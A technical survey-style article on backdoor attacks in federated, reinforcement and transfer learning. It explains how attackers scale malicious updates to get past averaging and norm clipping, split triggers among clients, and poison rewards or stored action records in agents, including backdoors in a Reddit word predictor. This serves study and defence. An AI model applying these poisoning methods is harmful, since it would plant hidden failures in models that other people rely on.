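# Backdoor attacks and defences in federated, reinforcement and transfer learning

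## What is a backdoor, and how do the three kinds of training differ?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Some researchers call it a "trojan". Much of the early work concerned image classifiers that one party trains on one fixed dataset, but many models are trained in other ways. In federated learning, many parties train one model together without sharing their data. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act from rewards. In transfer learning, a user takes a model that someone else trained and adapts it to a new task. The three differ in where an attacker can introduce a backdoor and in what a defender can inspect.

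### The BadNets attack

The standard example is an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described in *BadNets*. They picked random training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made copies with one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They labelled each copy as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. Then they trained an ordinary network on the original images and the marked copies. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the same network without the attack. It gave marked digits the false label more than 99% of the time.

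In principle, the backdoor could be a separate network that detects only the bright pixels and overrides the digit classifier when it finds them. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, but training on the poisoned images finds weights that make a single network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

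They repeated the attack on US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With each of three sticker designs, the network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. But with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

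### Two aims in one loss

The attacker wants a model that is right on clean inputs and wrong, in a chosen way, on triggered ones. Both aims fit into one training objective. Let $f_w$ be the network with weights $w$, $G(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, $S(y)$ the label that the attacker wants in place of the true label $y$, and $\ell$ the loss, which is large when a prediction misses its label. The attacker looks for weights that solve

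$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f_w(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\big[\ell(f_w(G(x)),\,S(y))\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to ordinary performance. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to this objective that penalises triggers a person or a program could spot. BadNets is the special case in which that term drops out, the trigger stays fixed and $\lambda = m/(N-m)$, where $m$ of the $N$ training examples carry the trigger. With this value, the weighted sum of the two averages equals the total loss over the poisoned dataset divided by the constant $N-m$. So anyone who trains in the normal way on the poisoned data minimises the attacker's objective without knowing it, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training program.

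Three numbers describe a backdoor attack and its outcome. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images and a test set of 10,000 are each divided equally among ten classes. The attacker alters 500 training images, for a poisoning rate of 1%. The finished model labels 9,300 of the clean test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 93%. The evaluator then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the attacker's target class, and the model assigns 8,820 of them to that class, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%.

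The choice of those 9,000 images affects the ASR. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test set. By that definition, a classifier without a backdoor already scores about 10% on ten equally sized classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. A clean accuracy of 93% also means little unless we know what the same model would have scored without the attack.

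### Two neighbouring attacks

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse them. An adversarial example is an input with small, often invisible changes that make a model err. To find such changes, the attacker searches for weak spots in a finished, untampered model. A backdoor attacker creates the weak spot and can choose an ordinary object, such as a yellow note, to trigger it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

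Cruder kinds of poisoning only make the model worse. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, call these denial-of-service attacks. The attacker scrambles training labels, for instance, until the model recognises every class badly. Anyone who tests the model on clean data will see the damage. Such tests can also expose some attacks with a narrower aim. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on collaborative training in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they point out that a validation set would have revealed the attack.

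The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, among other criteria. A backdoor attack occurs at the same stage as crude poisoning, but it has the same goal as many adversarial examples, which is to make the model produce an error the attacker has chosen.

### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people would rather not upload, such as what they type on a phone. The phones, or hospitals, or whoever holds the data, are the clients. A central server coordinates them. One round of the standard method, FedAvg, runs as follows:

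1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends with weights $w^k_{t+1}$.
3. Each client sends its result back, and the server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more.

With $n$ as the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, the averaging step is

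$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} \;=\; w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t .$$

The difference $\Delta_k$ is the client's update. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The clients therefore do the training, and the server never sees a training example. It can inspect the updates, or only their sum if the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual contributions. Even a server that sees each update has trouble judging it, because no one person's phone holds a fair sample of everybody's data, so honest updates also differ from one another. McMahan and colleagues named clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem but did not study it. They also saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them. Discarding updates helps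 privacy, but it leaves the server with no record to check if someone discovers a backdoor months later.

Federated learning has no set end point. The operator can keep running rounds as clients gather new data, and a malicious client may join a few rounds and then leave while the others continue.

### Deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of a dataset of correct answers. At each time step $t$, it observes a state $s_t$, such as the screen of a video game, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$, maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected return, which is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ over an episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1,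 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so many algorithms estimate how good each action was. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $V(s)$ the average of that quantity over the actions its policy would choose. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

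The formula on the right gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return $J$ rises. If the average action in some state leads to a return of 5 and moving left leads to 7, moving left has an advantage of 2 and becomes more likely. Only the differences between actions matter, so if every action in a state leads to the same return, the agent learns nothing about what to do there. Reward poisoning, in which the attacker alters the rewards, therefore has to change how the actions compare.

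In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first backdoors in reinforcement learning agents. They considered two training arrangements. In one, the user pays an outside provider to train the agent and sees only the finished policy. In the other, the user runs the training and can monitor it, but the attacker has built or tampered with the environment. Training usually stops after a set number of steps (80 million states in their Atari games), and the user then deploys the policy unchanged. Some agents keep learning after deployment, and Kiourti and colleagues thought these needed more protection before anyone relied on them.

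The trigger can also be something other than a patch. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a study of defences for agents, distinguishes triggers placed on the agent's observations from triggers made up of an opponent's moves. In the second kind, a particular sequence of actions in a two-player game activates the backdoor.

Clean accuracy and ASR are hard to apply to reinforcement learning agents. Most states have no single correct action to use as a label, and one poor move may do no harm even if a run of them would lose the game. Kiourti and colleagues therefore defined the attacker's aims in terms of returns. The backdoored policy should achieve about the same return as a cleanly trained one when the trigger is absent, and a far lower return when it is present. As a control, they added that the trigger should leave a cleanly trained agent's return roughly unchanged, since otherwise it might only be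 a distracting patch on the screen.

They also measured two things that the return does not show. The first is how often the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present, which was 99–100% across the games. An honest agent sometimes takes that action too, so this figure needs a baseline. The second is time to failure, which they measured in the game Breakout by inserting the trigger into every state from a random moment on and counting the states until the agent lost a life. Backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 states on average, about the time between two hits of the ball, while an honest agent lasted 723. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states and the honest one 613.

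The agent that had learned to act at random when triggered failed after 20 states, the fastest of the three attacks and so the most damaging by this measure. It had no target action, so a target-action rate could not have measured the attack's effect.

### Transfer learning

Training a large network from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so many users start from one that already exists. In pre-training, a provider trains a network on a broad or related task. The encoder, $h_\theta$, is the part of this network that turns raw inputs into useful features. The user adds a small output network $g_\phi$ for their own task, called the downstream task, and then fine-tunes the combined network $g_\phi(h_\theta(x))$ by training it on a smaller dataset. The user can freeze the encoder's layers, which keeps $\theta$ as delivered and trains only $\phi$, or leave them unfrozen, in which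 case both change but $\theta$ still starts from the provider's values.

Gu and colleagues took a network trained on three classes of US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers (the feature extractor), widened the output to five classes and retrained the remaining layers on Swedish signs. An attacker who poisons the US network does not know which classes the user will want, so a fixed target label may have no counterpart in the new task. They therefore defined success more loosely, as the adapted model giving a different answer on triggered inputs from a model built on a network without the backdoor.

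In transfer learning, two parties train the model in turn, and the attacker finishes before the user starts. The user stops training when the adapted model is good enough. According to Li and colleagues, a user of a third-party model controls how inputs reach it, but not the original training data or schedule. The user can also change the weights if the provider releases them, though not if it offers only remote access. But Hallaji and colleagues note that public platforms hold many variants of the same pre-trained network, and that nobody can easily tell a tampered variant from a refined one by inspecting the weights.

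### Earlier surveys

The survey literature is mostly divided by training method. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an early general review, grouped defences by whether they remove a backdoor without first detecting it, inspect the model or data offline, inspect inputs as they arrive, or repair the model after a detection. Li and colleagues built their framework around image classification, and Abbasi and colleagues cover only computer vision. Federated learning has its own surveys. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) covers both backdoors and attacks on privacy, and *SoK* (2026), a review of federated attacks that spread the trigger over several clients, cites at least four surveys on federated backdoors alone. Hallaji and colleagues cover both federated and transfer learning but not agents.

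The closest precedent for a comparison across all three settings is *A Survey on Attacks and Their Countermeasures in Deep Learning* (Ali, Chen and colleagues, *IEEE Access*, 2023). It compares ordinary deep networks with federated, transfer and deep reinforcement learning, whereas previous surveys, by its account, had covered only one or two of these. It deals with attacks on deep learning in general, including backdoors.

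## How is a backdoor planted in a federated model?

A malicious client in federated learning can poison its own data, much as Gu and colleagues poisoned their digit images, then train as usual and send the server its update. This rarely works well, because the server averages that update with many honest ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a far stronger attack, in which the client enlarges its update to offset the averaging. Other researchers then disputed whether a server could stop such attacks by limiting the size of each update.

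### How averaging dilutes a poisoned update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the averaging step as

$$G' \;=\; G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G).$$

Here $G$ stands for the weights of the current joint model, $G'$ for those of the next one and $L_i$ for the local model that client $i$ sends back. The server picks $m$ of the system's $n$ clients for the round ($n$ now counts clients, not examples). The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the joint model moves. When $\eta = n/m$, the average of the local models replaces the joint model, while a smaller $\eta$ moves it only part of the way towards that average.

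Suppose that $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$. Each update then has a weight of 1/100. If the attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and sends it unchanged, its update moves the joint model 1% of the way from $G$ to $X$. That is usually too little to change the model's output on triggered inputs, and in the next round the honest clients continue training on data without the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor planted this way quickly disappears from the joint model. The attacker has to take part often, and even then the joint model learns the backdoor slowly.

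### Model replacement

The attacker would like the next joint model to be $X$ itself. Let $\tilde L$ be the model that the attacker submits. Setting $G' = X$ in the averaging step and solving for $\tilde L$ gives

$$\tilde L \;=\; G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{\text{honest}}(L_i - G) \;\approx\; G + \gamma\,(X - G), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}.$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it leaves out the last sum. This does little harm when the joint model is close to convergence, because each honest client's update then reflects its own data and the updates mostly cancel. Early in training, the honest clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates add up and overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared.

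Ignoring the honest updates, suppose one weight is 0.20 in the joint model and 0.23 in the attacker's model, with $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so that $\gamma = 100$. The attacker submits $0.20 + 100 \times 0.03 = 3.20$. The server adds one hundredth of the 3.00 change, and the weight becomes 0.23, as the attacker wanted. If the attacker had submitted 0.23, the weight would have moved only to 0.2003.

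With $\gamma = 50$, the attacker submits 1.70 and the weight ends at 0.215, halfway between the two models. The backdoor in a network halfway between $G$ and $X$ need not be half as effective, because the network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. In a word-prediction test with $n/\eta = 100$, the backdoor worked every time at $\gamma = 100$ and worked well at lower values. A lower $\gamma$ also leaves the submitted model closer to $G$, which makes it less conspicuous.

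The attacker in this scenario fully controls one or a few clients, for example through malware on a phone. It chooses their data, how they train and what weights they send, but it does not control the server or the honest clients. To build $X$, it trains a copy of the current joint model on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples.

### Semantic backdoors

The trigger of a semantic backdoor is a feature that an ordinary photo or sentence may already have, so nobody has to alter the input. In the BadNets experiments, by contrast, someone had to add pixels to an image or stick a note on a sign. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Anyone who photographs a green car or types those words activates the backdoor.

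An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor is triggered can choose a rare feature, such as a special hat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. To do this with adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards. With a semantic backdoor, the existing billboards would trigger the error in every car that ran the model.

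"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested three triggers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The 50,000 training images were divided unevenly among 100 clients, and only the attacker received photos with these features. When the server picked one malicious client in a single round, model replacement immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, after which it declined gradually. Accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning in a single round failed to plant the backdoor. Over 100 rounds, model replacement with 1% of the clients under the attacker's control worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

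The CIFAR-10 results rest on very few photos. The dataset has 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 with striped walls, and the test for each trigger used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photos that the attacker had not trained on. No honest client had such photos, which also helped the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say the attack still succeeds when honest clients hold similar photos, but the joint model loses the backdoor sooner.

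In the word-prediction experiment, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 were picked per round. By compromising 8 of the roughly 80,000 participants, the attacker reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. That is high for a chosen sentence, because the model's ordinary next-word accuracy is at most about 20%. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning needed 400 malicious participants for the same result, but the results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer.

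A single malicious update could also plant ten backdoor sentences. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point, though the update had to be larger. Model replacement could also plant a BadNets-style pixel pattern, whereas data poisoning left the ASR for that pattern at 10%, no better than chance.

### Norm clipping and added noise

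Multiplying an update by 100 makes it conspicuously large, so a server might cap the size of every update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defence together with added noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also seriously reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. Each writer was a client, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s from selected writers as 1s. Most tests targeted 30 writers, who had about 300 images of 7s between them. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold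 correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

Their main defence, norm clipping, shrinks any update whose length exceeds a bound $M$:

$$\Delta_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}.$$

With $M = 3$, an update of length 2 passes unchanged, while one of length 90 is scaled down to length 3. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the bound and trains a model that stays within it. If one of 30 equally weighted clients is malicious, it can move the joint model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 in a round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound hardly affected honest clients, but it limited the attacker to little more influence than a large honest update has.

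Sun and colleagues tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 with one attacker in every round, so 3.3% of clients were malicious. A bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but also adding a small amount of random noise to each weight helped. They took this idea from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one participant can affect a model, though they used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The exact amount is not quite clear, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but a figure caption uses the symbol for the standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times weaker.

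Even without a defence, the attack in these experiments did worse once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, whereas the Reddit attack worked with only 8 malicious users in 80,000 (0.01%). The tasks were different, but the honest clients' data probably matters too. On EMNIST, honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled 7s, and training on them could undo the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues tested a small network on one dataset of digits, and they offered no general way to choose the bound or the noise. They also noted that a stronger attack might be possible within a given bound, particularly if the attacker could plan over several rounds. Secure aggregation adds another difficulty because it hides each client's update from the server, which then cannot measure the update's length. Clients could prove cryptographically that they had respected the bound, but doing this efficiently was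 still an open problem.

### Edge-case backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with backdoors on inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, which they call edge cases. Formally, a set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has probability $P_X(x) \le p$ for some small $p > 0$. The inputs are rare but not bizarre, and a model trained without the attack would normally classify them correctly. The attacker just gives them the wrong label.

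| Data | Clients (per round) | Rare inputs | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photos | 1,000 (10) | people in traditional Cretan costume | an unrelated class |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
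| Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | sentences about Athens | an unflattering last word |

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but it does not undo the change. In the EMNIST tests of Sun and colleagues, honest clients could undo it by training on their own images of 7s. If no honest client has pictures of Southwest planes, little in honest training corrects the error, and the attacker's small changes can accumulate over many rounds.

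Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker. The first can change only its local data and must train the same way as other clients. The second can also change the training procedure, and regularly pulls its model back to within a set distance of the joint model to keep its update small. The third combines this limit with the scaling used in model replacement. They report that the attacks work when 0.5–1% of all clients are malicious.

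In tests against defences, the attacker took part in one round in ten. On images and tweets, the two attackers who controlled training got past norm clipping, weak noise and several robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average with something less sensitive to outliers. On EMNIST the clipping bound was 2, tighter than the bound of 3 that had been enough in Sun and colleagues' tests, although the networks differed. The attacker who could change only the data also got past clipping, but more slowly. This attacker failed against Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to its neighbours, and, on images, against a variant that accepts several updates.

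The attack depends on how rare its inputs are in honest clients' data. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, though it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of the examples. Heavier noise could stop the backdoor, but it lowered overall accuracy and most harmed the recognition of Southwest planes. A server operator who relied on noise would therefore protect the model but make it less accurate for clients with unusual data.

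They also proved, under certain conditions, that a network with adversarial examples has a backdoored version nearby. The proof changes the weights $W_l$ of one layer by some amount $D$. For ordinary inputs, the layer's output must stay the same. For the rare inputs, it must become what an adversarial perturbation would have produced. If $x^{(l)}$ is the signal entering the layer and $e(x)$ is the change that the perturbation makes to that signal, the two requirements are

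$$D\,x^{(l)} = 0 \ \ \text{(ordinary inputs)}, \qquad D\,x^{(l)} = W_l\,e(x) \ \ \text{(rare inputs)}.$$

These are linear equations in $D$, and they have a solution if the signals from all the examples are linearly independent. The solution is small if the adversarial perturbations are small and the signals are well separated. If a rare input produces almost the same signal as an ordinary one, $D$ has to be large to map the two signals to different outputs, which gives an attacker a reason to prefer unusual inputs.

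The independence condition is demanding because a layer needs at least as many units as there are examples, and most layers have far fewer units than a training set has examples. The theorem also shows only that backdoored weights exist, and a malicious client still has to move the average towards them. For both reasons, the experiments are better evidence for the attack than the proof is.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

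All of these attacks can work with one malicious client at a time. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the distributed backdoor attack for an attacker who controls several. According to the paper, every malicious client in earlier attacks trained on the same complete trigger. The distributed attack cuts the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one. In the paper's image experiments, the trigger is four short horizontal bars in the top left corner, and each of four malicious clients adds one bar to its training images. After averaging, the joint model responds to all four bars together.

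They reported that this attack was stronger, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one attacker using the whole trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and researchers who develop federated defences often test them against it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger, because the distributed attack also has four malicious clients instead of one. Averaging dilutes each client's contribution, so four clients could be expected to do better whatever trigger they used.

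*SoK*, the 2026 review of these attacks, searched the literature up to 5 November 2026 and examined nineteen of them. It found no study that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. So it ran the comparison itself, in 875 training runs on image classifiers with small patches as triggers and FedAvg as the averaging rule. The central design has three arms:

- **A:** one malicious client uses the whole trigger.
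- **B:** four malicious clients all use the whole trigger.
- **C:** four malicious clients use one piece each.

The difference between A and B is the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between B and C is the effect of splitting. The arms share the same data, clients and order of selection. In the main setting, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, and 100 rounds without the attackers followed. The malicious clients did not scale up their updates. The results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, are averages over five random seeds:

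| Arm | ASR when the attack ended | ASR 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| A: one client, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| B: four clients, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| C: four clients, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Three extra attackers raised the ASR by about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger made almost no difference at first and lowered the ASR by about 10 points later. Across all the settings where *SoK* measured it, adding attackers raised the ASR with every seed, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. The largest gains came from using 14 attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

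That second range covers only cases where both attacks had the same chance to tune their training. On two small networks, the split attack at first scored up to 56 points lower than the whole-trigger attack. But *SoK* had chosen the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole-trigger attack, and the split attack often needed longer. When each attack used its best setting, the split attack matched or slightly beat the whole-trigger attack.

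*SoK* also recreated a version of the original experiment, in which the attackers send scaled-up updates one after another. A hundred rounds later, the split attack had kept 8.5 points more ASR than a single attacker who had acted once, so the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported did appear. But four attackers with the whole trigger had kept 22.8 points more. A single attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. In this setting, then, the number of malicious updates mattered much more than the splitting. (An adapted version of Neurotoxin, a method for making one attacker's backdoor last longer, did no better than the plain single attacker in the main experiment.)

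### Layout and single pieces

Splitting can still help if the pieces are far apart. In the original layout, the four bars sit within a few pixels of each other, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 the split attack was 9.6 points behind the whole trigger after 100 honest rounds. When *SoK* moved the bars 8 pixels apart, the split attack was 3.8 points ahead, and with one bar in each corner of the image it was 16.6 points ahead. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's ASR by 28.5 points and the whole trigger's by only 2.3. The corner layout also put the split attack 18.5 points ahead on grey versions of the same photos, but on German traffic signs the gain was only 2.6 points.

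Nobody yet knows why the corners help. Moving the bars there changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. These tests were added after the main results were known, and *SoK* treats them as exploratory. With five seeds, even a difference in the same direction every time has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 on a sign test, so consistency across datasets is stronger evidence than any one comparison. On the two small networks, the split attack did far worse than the whole trigger even in the corner layout, and *SoK* did not repeat that test with longer local training.

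In the split attack, each malicious client trains on images with only its own bar, all labelled with the attacker's class. No training example requires the four bars to appear together, so the model can learn each bar as a separate trigger. In arm B, every poisoned image contains all four bars, so the model can rely on the combination.

*SoK* measured this by testing every subset of the pieces. In models from arm C, the best single bar typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in arm B. One bar alone reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, and in none of those trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the four bars together could therefore miss a bar that still works alone. *SoK* examined fifteen papers that used the distributed attack to evaluate a defence or as a baseline for another attack, and none tested the pieces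 separately.

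## How is a backdoor planted in a reinforcement learning agent?

A malicious client in federated learning can give triggered images any label, but a reinforcement learning agent has no labels to change. The attacker therefore has to make the target action appear to bring a higher return, usually by altering rewards. Two other features of reinforcement learning make this harder. The agent's actions determine what data it sees, so an agent that never tries the target action never receives the altered reward. One action can also affect many later steps, so the target action may reduce future return by more than the altered reward adds.

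### TrojDRL

TrojDRL, the 2019 attack by Kiourti and colleagues, adds a trigger to a few of the game screens used to train the agent. The trigger is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner. On a triggered screen, the attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and to −1 if it takes any other action.

These rewards give the target action an advantage over the average action in the same state. If the agent is equally likely to choose each of four actions, and we ignore later rewards, the average reward on a triggered screen is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The target action therefore has an advantage of 1.5 and the other three have −0.5 each, so training makes the target action more likely.

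Kiourti and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker from a weak one. The strong attacker runs the training and can alter states, rewards and the agent's actions. It substitutes the target action on half of the triggered screens and a different action on the other half, so the agent is sure to experience the rewards for both. The weak attacker controls only the environment and has to wait until the agent tries the target action. Neither attacker can change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

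In the untargeted version of the attack, the attacker replaces the agent's action on triggered screens with a random one and always sets the reward to +1. The agent then learns to spread its choices over many actions when the trigger appears.

The experiments covered six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The backdoored agents played about as well as normal ones until the trigger appeared, and then played badly. The targeted attacks required poisoning as few as 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The untargeted attack needed more (80,000 states in Crazy Climber), as did attacks with smaller triggers. All six games have a short list of possible actions. Kiourti and colleagues expected the attack to work on agents with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, but did not test this.

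### Why fixed rewards can fail

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that no fixed pair of rewards works in every environment. A simple example comes from their follow-up paper, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has two actions in its starting state. The target action ends the episode with nothing. The other leads to a state that pays 1 at every later step, for ever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, those payments are worth

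$$0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} = 99.$$

If the trigger is present and the attacker sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for the other, the target action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 99 = 98, so the agent does better to ignore the trigger. A fixed reward of ±50 would be enough here, but the necessary amount grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

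Large rewards can also spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour. In another example from the SleeperNets paper, the agent can take a fast or a slow route to the finish. On the slow route it meets more triggered states in training and can collect the attacker's bonus more often, so it learns to take the slow route even when no trigger is present. The user may then notice that the agent is performing badly.

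### Setting rewards after the episode

SleeperNets adjusts each reward to what happened next. If the attacker has added the trigger to state $s_t$ and the target action is $a^+$, the new reward is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^+] - \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts the discounted return that the agent can expect from the next state. This cancels the future return in the agent's total, leaving only the 1 or 0. In the two-action example, the target action is now worth 1, while the other is worth 0 − 99 + 99 = 0. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier so that a triggered state doesn't make the states before it look better or worse than they are, which removes the reason to prefer the slow route.

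To make these changes, the attacker has to know the return that followed each step it alters. A TrojDRL attacker cannot know this because it intervenes while the episode is still running. The SleeperNets attacker waits until the episode ends, picks some steps at random, calculates the return that followed each, and rewrites the stored states and rewards before the agent learns from them. It needs access to the computer on which the agent trains, but it doesn't need to change any actions.

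In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the altered environment always takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal for the original task in normal ones. The proof assumes that

- the trigger never occurs naturally,
- each triggered state corresponds to exactly one normal state,
- the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy, and
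- rewards can be as large as the attacker likes.

In practice, the attacker can only estimate those values from finished episodes, and training may not find an optimal policy. The attack still reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in all six test environments, which included simulated driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games. The poisoned agents' average clean return was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. The attacker stopped poisoning whenever the ASR reached 100%, which lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task.

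The version of TrojDRL in this comparison could not change actions. Its attack success rate ranged from 57.2% in Highway Merge, a driving task, to 99.8% in Breakout. In a car-racing game it reached 73.0%, but the agent's return without the trigger fell to 26.6% of normal, a drop users would probably notice.

### Attacks with bounded rewards

In the two-action example, SleeperNets gives a reward of −99 where every genuine reward is 0 or 1. A user could find this reward by checking for impossible values, and many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range anyway. Normal rewards in Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but Rathbun and colleagues found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values as low as −5 and as high as +6. Kiourti and colleagues had described TrojDRL's rewards as within the normal range, but they took that range to be −1 to 1, and a reward of −1 is impossible in Q\*bert.

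If all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the target action in the example is worth at most 1 and the alternative at least 99. A strong attacker can force the agent to take the target action more often, but the action still ends the episode, so these values don't change.

The follow-up attack, Q-Incept, instead falsifies the agent's stored record of its actions. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the stored state and replaces the stored action with the target action. Suppose a simulated car drove forward and stayed safely on the road. The altered record shows that the car saw the trigger, turned right and stayed safe. In the two-action example, the record now shows the target action followed by a future worth 99. With a bonus of 1, the target action is worth 100, compared with 99 for the alternative.

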